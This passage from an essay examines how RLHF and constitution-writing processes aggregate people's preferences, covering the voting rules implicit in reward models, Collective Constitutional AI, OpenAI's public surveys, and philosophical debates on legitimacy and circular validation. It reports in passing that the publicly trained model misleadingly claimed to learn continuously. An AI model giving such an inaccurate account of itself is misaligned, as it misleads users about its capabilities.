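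The comparisons would be the same if the minority lost only 0.1, and X would then be better on average by 0.67. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from such comparisons, however many it has. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

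Average welfare isn't a neutral standard either. It assumes that one person's loss of 5 can be compared with another's gain of 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who believes in majority rule could defend X. But a developer who reports 70 per cent accuracy as evidence that the reward model is right has sided with the majority without defending that choice.

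### The voting rule inside the training

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided the data are unlimited and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score here is its average chance of beating another response drawn from the same set. With more than two responses, this ranking doesn't always match majority preferences.

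Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Raising a response's score raises the share of comparisons that the model predicts it will win. If the predicted share is below the actual share, raising the score improves the fit, and if it is above, lowering the score does. The two shares must therefore be equal for every response at the best fit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the scores rank the responses in the same order as the actual shares.

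For the nine stakeholders and their three policies, training would rank B first, A second and C third. Nine people comparing three pairs make 27 comparisons, and this order matches 16 of them, or 59 per cent. The order B, C, A would score higher in testing, matching 17, or 63 per cent, because five of the nine prefer C to A. A developer who selected reward models by held-out accuracy would therefore reject the one that fitted the data best. Training and the accuracy test favour different voting rules, even if nobody deliberately chose either rule.

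Cleaning the data can change the rule again. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Among the nine stakeholders, this would put C above A.

Borda scores also depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B to A. The developer adds a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than the original. A gets 6 Borda points, B gets 7 and the paraphrase gets 2, so B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind. This matters for chatbots because language models easily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded groups of similar responses,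 but a designer must still decide what counts as similar.

Real reward models cannot give every response a separate score, because they have to generalize to new ones. Researchers have proved that this can make a model rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Every held-out comparison of that pair would reveal the error, but an average over thousands of other pairs could easily hide it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that even with separate scores, a reward model can match the majority on every pair only if majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In their model of how people rank responses, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

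### How much welfare can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that a training method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. Each person's welfare from a response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose with some randomness. As before, a higher $\beta$ means that choices follow welfare more closely.

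The randomness helps, because people who care little choose less consistently. In the example of answers X and Y, suppose people follow the formula that reward models assume. Someone who gains 1 from X chooses it 73 per cent of the time, and someone who loses 5 chooses it less than 1 per cent of the time. X wins only 51 per cent of comparisons, and if the majority gained 0.8 instead of 1, Y would win. But this depends on people choosing less consistently when less is at stake, and people who slightly prefer a cheerful tone may still choose it every time.

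Even under these assumptions, some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* gives an upper limit of 5.1 for the Borda winner, which is twice as high.

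Gölz and colleagues also found that with the penalty for drifting, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace this to a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the chatbot would originally have given. Without a mismatch, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers can therefore avoid the exponential growth by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's own responses, though this doesn't remove the loss that every method shares.

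An alternative called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. Without scoring each response, it trains a chatbot to produce responses that people prefer as often as possible to those of any rival chatbot. When majority preferences form a cycle, it mixes several responses. It would still not help the 30 per cent in the original example. If people always choose what is better for them, a majority chooses X over Y, so Nash learning always gives X.

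Asking each person for more information could help more. If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided population with strong feelings produces the same data as an indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. Developers could then choose openly between maximizing average welfare and protecting whoever does worst, though they would still need to defend that choice.

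### What developers do with disagreement

Some disagreement may not reflect preferences, since people often answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, look for such answers by checking whether annotators are consistent. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Such a large change makes consistency worth checking. But removing annotators also changes whose views count, and a consistency check wouldn't catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "supportive".

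Annotators may also find several responses acceptable, even though the usual method has them choose only one. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge each response on its own, with three people judging the three responses to each prompt. For 79 per cent of 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so a forced choice would have discarded at least one of them. Chua and colleagues attribute the multiple approvals to coexisting cultural and historical perspectives, such as dating the country's independence to 1957 or its formation to 1963. The percentage alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because participants approved 65 per cent of all responses, and approving at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern for about 80 per cent of prompts.

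Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens to a model's behaviour in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases. Men rated responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Chance-corrected agreement on toxicity within demographic groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect.

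The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. That gap was more than twice the gap between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning mattered more than the choice of raters.

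The training sets also differed in size, which may explain part of the result. Requiring unanimity left about one response in seven, while keeping every rating gave about three ratings per response. But size cannot explain why averaging did so much better than using one person's rating, since both leave a single rating for each response. Averaging keeps some information about how divided people were and also cancels some individual error, but the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

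Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. They measured safety with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. This check did not depend directly on the participants' ratings, so it could have shown that keeping disagreement made the models more toxic. But it applied a single standard of toxicity, although the participants disagreed about what was toxic. A participant who thought the original responses were harmless could accept all the reported scores and still not consider the new models safer.

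## Constitutions for AI written with public input

Annotators rarely see the rules that emerge from their choices. Some developers instead write the rules in ordinary language, and a few have asked the public to help. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model then picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developers use these picks to train a chatbot. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of annotators.

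In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write a constitution for an AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that the resulting language model was, to their knowledge, the first trained on principles that a group of people had chosen together.

### Recruiting a public

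A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow the researchers to match the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because they had received too many spam submissions in pilots without this filter.

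Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never read about or discuss it. The filter probably excluded people who take no interest in chatbots but will have to deal with them anyway, for instance through an employer or a benefits office.

### From votes to principles

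Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries. The researchers counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because no constitution could give the model that ability.

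Polis then looked for people who voted alike and sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This score is the product, over all groups $g$, of the estimated probability that a member of $g$ agrees with the statement. It works like the Nash rule in the health programme's planner, but with opinion groups in place of clauses. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. The invented examples below assume that the larger group contains 65 per cent of participants.

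| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be polite" | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| "Never censor opinions" | 99% | 62% | 86% | 0.61 | No |
| "Answer only in English" | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

Politeness and free speech have the same overall support, but free speech is left out because the smaller group has doubts about it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is too simple for these two groups, since either could block a statement, but it fairly describes what happens to a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. For example, the 5 per cent who object to English-only answers, perhaps because they speak another language at home, cannot block anything.

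The researchers chose the 0.723 cutoff only to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas as well. This made the two documents easier to compare and reduced the risk of problems in training, but it also meant that the number of public ideas included depended on the length of the company's document.

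The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities.

Requiring consensus also removed some of the hardest questions. A statement putting the common good before individual rights failed, as did one putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The principles that passed include choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile". Few people would oppose these principles, but they give a model little guidance. On half of the statements, the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes were at least 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take the lack of polarization as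 a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides, though they accept that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be fair, for example, but they may disagree about what a fair answer to a question about affirmative action would be.

### What the tests of the model measured

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. Any systematic difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions, but with only one model of each kind, the researchers could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

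The models were nearly equal in ability. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 72.4 and 85.2 per cent for the other model. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The models' scores for harm differed by 22 Elo points, which means that one model would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The paper uses both "harmfulness" and "harmlessness" as names for this score, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

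The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given information cannot answer a question. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The test did not depend on the participants' votes and could have shown that public input made the model more prejudiced. Its scoring is still based on the view that avoiding stereotypes is right, which most participants apparently shared.

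On a test based on US opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. People can want a chatbot to stay neutral even on questions they have strong views about. If Huang and colleagues are right, a developer who judged the model by how closely it matched public opinion would have penalized it for doing what the public had asked.

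The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model replied, more accurately, that its knowledge was fixed during training. Huang and colleagues connect the public model's reply to a principle about learning from mistakes, which participants had approved. The reply may have followed that principle, but it was misleading and broke several other principles in the same constitution that call for truthfulness.

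None of these tests directly measured how well the model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow specific principles.

The tests provide even less evidence that the principles were right. They show that a publicly written constitution can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, which matters to developers who fear that consultation would ruin the product. But the scores could have been just as good if participants had voted for a principle that harmed a group the bias test does not cover.

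The case for the process is that every participant could propose statements and vote, the researchers set their moderation criteria in advance, and they published anonymized votes and code, so an auditor could recompute the result with a different cut-off or voting rule. But participants did not deliberate together, see how a principle would affect the model's responses, or have a say in what should happen when principles conflicted. For example, one principle favours going along with a conversation "without filter", while another opposes giving advice on unlawful acts. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model, so its answer to a user who asks how to pick a lock depends on how it weighs the two principles.

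### OpenAI's survey and its internal review

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's existing rulebook for model behavior, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible responses to each and explaining their choices, rather than writing principles. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

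Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec. Repeating the exercise without the Model Spec, or with some of its rules reversed, would show how much.

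OpenAI used the disagreements to find possible changes. In one approach, a language model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated approach missed this preference. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not be sure it had understood their views correctly.

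The company's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and were less likely to accept changes to higher-ranking rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the reviewers clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people or groups, but the reviewers rejected this because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. They put off another change that participants had supported, allowing erotica for consenting adults, until they had done more research.

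The decision on political targeting shows why a developer might reasonably overrule a panel. Someone who sees one persuasive letter to one voter may find it harmless, and the example doesn't show what would happen if a campaign sent ten million, each written for its recipient. OpenAI says the survey was not designed to capture such wider effects. But the same review could also protect the company's interests, and participants could not challenge it. In Coyne's terms, their answers served as evidence but gave them no authority.

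OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the arrangement more fully. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider. OpenAI also published tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, the kind of check that the American experiment lacked. But a model could pass them all by following rules that users had asked the company to change.

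### Asking people for their reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released a dataset from the same survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used both participants' rankings and their criteria for a good response to each prompt. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the chatbot should avoid it) to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

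To score a response, the researchers multiply the average rating of each criterion it meets by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion, and add up the results. A criterion that one person rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people gave an average rating of 5. This weighting matters for the criteria that participants added, because nobody else saw them and each was rated only by the person who wrote it. On Polis, by contrast, other people voted on every new statement.

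A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In the full version, participants favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination but also a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. The shorter version omits both criteria and keeps a warning about the legal risks, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a rule against advertising for men only. The result is coherent, but it no longer records whether the chatbot should tell the manager that he is doing something wrong.

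To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues showed new responses to 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. Both groups preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of pairs correctly. This is a demanding fidelity check because the responses and some of the participants were new. Hitzig and colleagues do not present it as more than a fidelity check, and they warn that a higher score is not always better because scores reflect the biases of the people who wrote the criteria.

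### Why consult the public at all?

People defend public participation in AI for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different test of success. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, separate arguments based on outcomes from those based on process. On an outcome-based view, participation is worthwhile because it produces better systems, for instance by revealing needs that engineers would have missed. A developer can test whether it does, but on this view would have no reason to consult the public if a small team of experts did better. They class AI systems as a case of imperfect procedural justice, like Rawls's example of a criminal trial.

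Wielinga and Buijsman think that consulting the people whose lives a system affects is a way of treating them as equals, as well as a way to get better outcomes. This requires what they call voice, meaning a chance to be heard, and benevolence, meaning that decision-makers are willing to consider people's needs and make this clear. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, separate from the food charity project, on an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change its decisions, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman think this suggests that voice matters in itself, but concede that the participants may have discovered that no better division was available. The experiment also measured only perceived fairness.

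By these standards OpenAI did fairly well, because it let people explain their views and published its reasons for setting some of them aside. Wielinga and Buijsman also draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that justice requires people to take part in deciding the conditions under which they act. A company that surveys people and listens carefully can still fall well short of this, because it keeps all the power and is free to ignore the results.

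### Political justification without moral certainty

Steingrüber and Baum see public input as an attempt to fill the gap in justification left by moral uncertainty. It offers a political justification, which is that everyone affected had a say. The best argument for this concerns coercion. When a self-driving car won't go above a set speed, whoever set the limit leaves the driver no choice, rather than just ordering them to slow down. Coercion normally needs a justification, and if nobody can prove that the limit is right, giving those affected a share in the decision is a natural substitute.

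Steingrüber and Baum find several weaknesses in this argument. A user who can easily switch to another AI system isn't coerced, so a market with many differently aligned systems might remove the problem without a vote. Experts might also be able to justify their choices despite their uncertainty. One proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means rating each option by every plausible moral theory and weighting each rating by the probability that the theory is true. If a theory with a probability of 60 per cent gives an option a value of 1, and a rival with a probability of 40 per cent gives it −5, the expected value is $0.6\times1-0.4\times5=-1.4$, so the experts should prefer to do nothing. But people who disagree about morality will probably also disagree about these probabilities, and it is unclear how one theory's values can be compared with another's.

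The objection that applies most directly to public constitutions is that people with deep disagreements may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which is too thin to govern an AI system. Designers must then add detail and impose it on people who never agreed to it. The instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities has this problem. Americans approved it by a wide margin, but the model had to determine which qualities were good.

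Defenders of public input sometimes cite the jury theorem to argue that large groups are likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum reply that the theorem could also justify consulting a large enough group of experts. They add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which might be in tension with the doubt about moral truth that led designers to consult the public. The two need not conflict, because someone unsure whether there is a correct answer about assisted dying could hold a vote as a hedge, hoping the result will be correct if there is a correct answer and at least fair if there isn't. This hedge makes sense only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

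### Asking for both truth and legitimacy

The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov set a more demanding standard in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They require both political legitimacy and epistemic justification, meaning good reasons to think that a system's moral judgements are correct. The case for requiring both is that neither establishes the other. If a hospital's AI system refuses to discuss assisted death, a patient could accept that the rule came from a fair vote and still ask whether it is a good rule, or be convinced that it is good and still ask what right the hospital had to impose it.

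Steingrüber and Baum report that Schuster and Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgements, training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, and conclude that none of them is democratic. Steingrüber and Baum think this conclusion rests on a misunderstanding, because these are techniques for getting a system to follow norms, and someone has to choose the norms separately. Either philosophers or the public could write a constitution. The American experiment supports this argument, because the researchers used the same training method for both constitutions and changed only the list of principles.

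But whoever supplies the norms does not make all the choices, because some are built into the training method. Standard training on human feedback ranks responses by their Borda scores, whether or not anyone chose the Borda count. Constitutional AI leaves a model to settle conflicts between principles. Engineers who treat these as purely technical matters make moral decisions without noticing. The reply also shifts Schuster and Kilov's demand to the vote on Polis without meeting it, since one can still ask whether the vote gives anyone reason to think the principles are correct, or to accept them if they aren't.

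More seriously, the standard may be too high. Few laws come with good evidence that they are morally correct, yet people have reason to obey many of them. If an AI system may act on disputed questions only when its developer can show both truth and legitimacy, it may have to stay silent on most of them. Refusing to discuss assisted death, for example, is also a disputed choice, so silence would need the same two justifications.

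### Treating people's claims fairly

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a view of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Steingrüber and Baum quote their warning that aligning AI with a particular moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". Gabriel argued in 2020 that the task is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Huang and colleagues cite this argument and present their own method as one possible route to a fair process.

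This approach suits people who must share a system but hold different moral views. A religious user and an atheist may never agree on what makes a life good, but both can see why a chatbot should not belittle either of them. Thinking in terms of claims also helps explain why counting votes may not be enough. If 2 per cent of users are blind, their claim to a chatbot that works with a screen reader does not depend on how many sighted people vote for it. The public constitution includes a principle on accessibility, but only because enough people without disabilities supported it.

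However, fairness is also a disputed moral idea. Someone must decide who has a claim and how strong it is, and a user who thinks that animals or future generations have claims will object to any process limited to living adults. Steingrüber and Baum's bootstrapping problem therefore arises here too. *Position* raises a different worry about a related proposal, in which stakeholders negotiate the standards for AI systems. If most of the parties hold harmful values, a fair negotiation may endorse them.

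### A floor that no vote can lower

*Position*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, instead proposes minimum requirements that no majority may override. An AI system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it may not sacrifice accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to succeed. An assistant that lied to a patient to get him to take his medicine would break the rule against dishonesty even if his health improved. Beyond these requirements, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable differences, such as how much weight to give economic growth or conservation.

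The best argument for a floor is that majorities support some practices that harm them. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. They note that using bribes and connections can be a sensible way to cope with corrupt institutions. But an assistant that learned this attitude would help people arrange bribes and so keep the institutions corrupt. People also tend to say they want accurate answers but reward answers that agree with them. Asking for principles may avoid some of this problem, since the Americans who wrote a constitution included many demands for truth and evidence.

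Critics object that the floor reflects a Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each requirement has an external benchmark, such as facts for accuracy and results for competence. This is a good reply for those two requirements, but it exposes a gap in the argument, because Kazeev and Phan want the floor to exclude misogyny yet say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. An assistant could give accurate, honest and lawful advice to a father who wants his daughter, but not his son, to leave school at 16. Objecting to that advice requires a principle of equality, which is not one of the four requirements.

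Kazeev and Phan's wider scheme resembles Rawls's quasi-pure case, in which principles set the limits and a vote decides within them. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content worked similarly, except that the company set the limit alone. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators contest it. Someone would still have to rule on each challenge, and if the developer did so, the public could argue for a change but not make one.

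## Whether the checks are circular, compared case by case

Each AI system's designers offered some evidence that they had combined people's preferences well. That evidence could show different things depending on what they compared the result with.

| System | Who supplied the preferences | What designers checked the aggregate against | Error the check could reveal | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
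| Self-driving car (Moral Machine) | 1.3 million website visitors | A Borda vote among models of the same visitors | Averaging that distorts the vote | The models match the visitors, whose preferences are acceptable |
| Food charity | 23 staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organizations | Participants' new answers and interviews; past donations | A model that misrepresents someone; longer drives | Staff can speak for the people who eat the food |
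| Call planner | Whoever types the request | Simulated engagement in the named groups | A reward function that doesn't help those groups | Calls work as simulated, and those groups should come first |
| Heart allocation | 26 members of academic communities | Each person's further answers; the averaged score in a simulation | Weights that mispredict a person; failed training | The average should decide, and the 26 can speak for patients |
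| Chatbot reward models | Annotators | Comparisons withheld from training | A model that memorizes or oversimplifies | Annotators' shared judgements are sound |
| Public constitution | 1,002 US adults | Tests of ability, social bias and political opinion | Lost ability; more stereotyping | The principles are right, and the model follows them |
| OpenAI's dataset of criteria | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of new responses by old and new participants | Scores that fail on new responses or new people | Biases that participants share do no harm |

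Most of these checks compare people's preferences with other preferences from the same people or similar people. A few also measured something else, such as how far volunteers would drive, whether women kept listening or whether a chatbot relied on stereotypes. Some of the untested assumptions are factual. ARMMAN could make more calls and record whether they help every group as much as was assumed in the simulation, but the results would not show whether low-income women should get priority.

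### Checking a gauge against itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After a month of this she has a perfect record of agreement, and she decides that the gauge is reliable. It seems absurd to say she has learned this, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, some theories of knowledge imply that she has, provided the gauge happens to work.

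Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls procedures like Roxanne's no-lose investigations. She knows before she starts that nothing she records will count against the gauge, so her records should not count in its favour either. In another of his examples, a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man orders him to describe his conquests, and to make some up if he has none. The king will hear a convincing account whatever the truth is. An AI company that hired only annotators who shared its views, and then reported that they approved of its chatbot, would be in much the same position.

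An investigation is no-lose if no result could count against the claim being tested, so the same investigation can be no-lose for one claim and not for another. The Moral Machine system's comparison with a Borda vote could have counted against averaging, but no result could have counted against the visitors' preferences. Similarly, measuring held-out accuracy could not show that annotators choose badly.

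### Can perception vouch for itself?

Roxanne could check the tank with a dipstick, but she would have to look at the dipstick, and somebody might ask how she knows her eyes are reliable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, suspects that every good answer relies on perception. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, other people can look for themselves or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photographs. The success of predictions based on perception doesn't help either, because people use their senses to find out whether the predictions came true.

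Alston calls an argument epistemically circular if people can accept its premises only by relying on the source of belief they are defending. An argument that perception is reliable because it has a long record of being right is circular in this way, but it isn't logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises. Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If a person may believe what she sees without first proving that her eyes work, she is entitled to the premises, and the long record of true perceptions supports the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, since that person will doubt the premises too.

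Alston later admitted that this offers little reassurance, because a believer in crystal balls could also say that if the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. Likewise, a society with sound values and a society with deep prejudices could each approve of its own aggregated values and take that approval as confirmation.

Alston's argument might still help defend a public vote on a chatbot's rules. Judging values requires using values, just as checking the senses requires using the senses, and people trust their senses anyway. This is a good reply to critics who demand a check free of all value judgements, but it doesn't excuse a check as narrow as Roxanne's. She could have checked the gauge with a dipstick, since reading one depends on perception but not on the gauge. Similarly, a designer can test one preference against other things the same people value, such as annotators'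 liking for confident answers against their wish for true ones.

The comparison with perception is also weaker because perception often contradicts what people expect. Someone who steps into water on a path that looked dry discovers her mistake at once, whatever she wanted to believe. She discovers it with her senses, as Alston would insist, but they could have confirmed her first impression and didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's related point that if vision went wrong at random, people would end up with many inconsistent beliefs. They would notice the inconsistency, but they might not notice a systematic error, just as agreement rates cannot distinguish good judges from judges who are usually wrong.

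For values, the nearest counterpart is probably a reaction that people did not expect to have. Suppose a town votes for AI cameras in its care homes, and some who voted in favour are appalled to see residents fall silent whenever a camera turns towards them. They didn't choose this reaction, and it may lead them to reject a rule they had sincerely approved. But a person who cares little about privacy could watch the same scene and feel nothing, whereas everyone who steps in the puddle gets wet. Unlike the puddle, the reaction can also disappear just because people get used to the rule, and in a year the town may no longer mind the cameras.

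Alston once also defended trust in perception on practical grounds, since people have no real alternative to their deeply rooted ways of forming beliefs. People have no real alternative to making value judgements either, but a developer can replace or do without any particular survey, voting rule or reward model.

### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's method for testing some values against others is reflective equilibrium, which is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgements, those she made when she was well informed, calm and had nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and she continues until they agree. In the narrow version she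 changes only a few judgements. In the wide version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics, so her views may change a great deal.

The food charity's participants did something like the narrow version when they compared the rules they had written with their choices. Most preference data would not qualify even as a starting point, because an annotator hurrying through hundreds of comparisons is hardly making considered judgements.

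Coherent views can still be wrong, since someone convinced that killing at random is a duty could find principles to match. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial confident judgements are credible. This is often called the garbage-in, garbage-out objection, and *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* ranks it and circularity as the two most serious objections in the current literature.

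Defenders reply that the objection is fair to the narrow version but not to the wide one, because someone who has faced the rival arguments has at least had a chance to discover her errors. They add that no method saves everyone from error. A scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism may follow every laboratory procedure and still reach bad conclusions, and few people would blame the procedures. T. M. Scanlon denies that conscientiously seeking equilibrium always justifies a person in accepting the result. When two people reach different conclusions, he recommends finding where their reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there.

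These replies are reasonable, but they don't help much with a mistake that everyone shares. If everyone reflecting starts with the same error, and none of the arguments they know exposes it, they will have no disagreement to investigate. Expertise may not protect them either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements, and the effect was no smaller among specialists.

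Norman Daniels further proposed that a background theory should rest on different judgements from those that already support the principle. Suppose a company's staff think a chatbot should defer to parents when a teenager asks for advice, and they support this with a theory that teenagers cannot judge their own interests. If they believe the theory only because they already think parents should decide, it adds no support. If they took it from research on how teenagers make decisions, it does add support, because the research could have shown the opposite. For validation, this requirement seems the most useful part of the method because it helps designers find a check that could fail, though some critics consider it superfluous.

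### Correcting factual beliefs

Research on teenagers provides a check that doesn't depend on the staff's preferences, and the same approach works on stakeholders. Telling the clinic's patients that the higher dose works no faster could reverse their choice without anyone questioning what they want. This check assumes that the false belief caused their preference and that they trust whoever corrects them.

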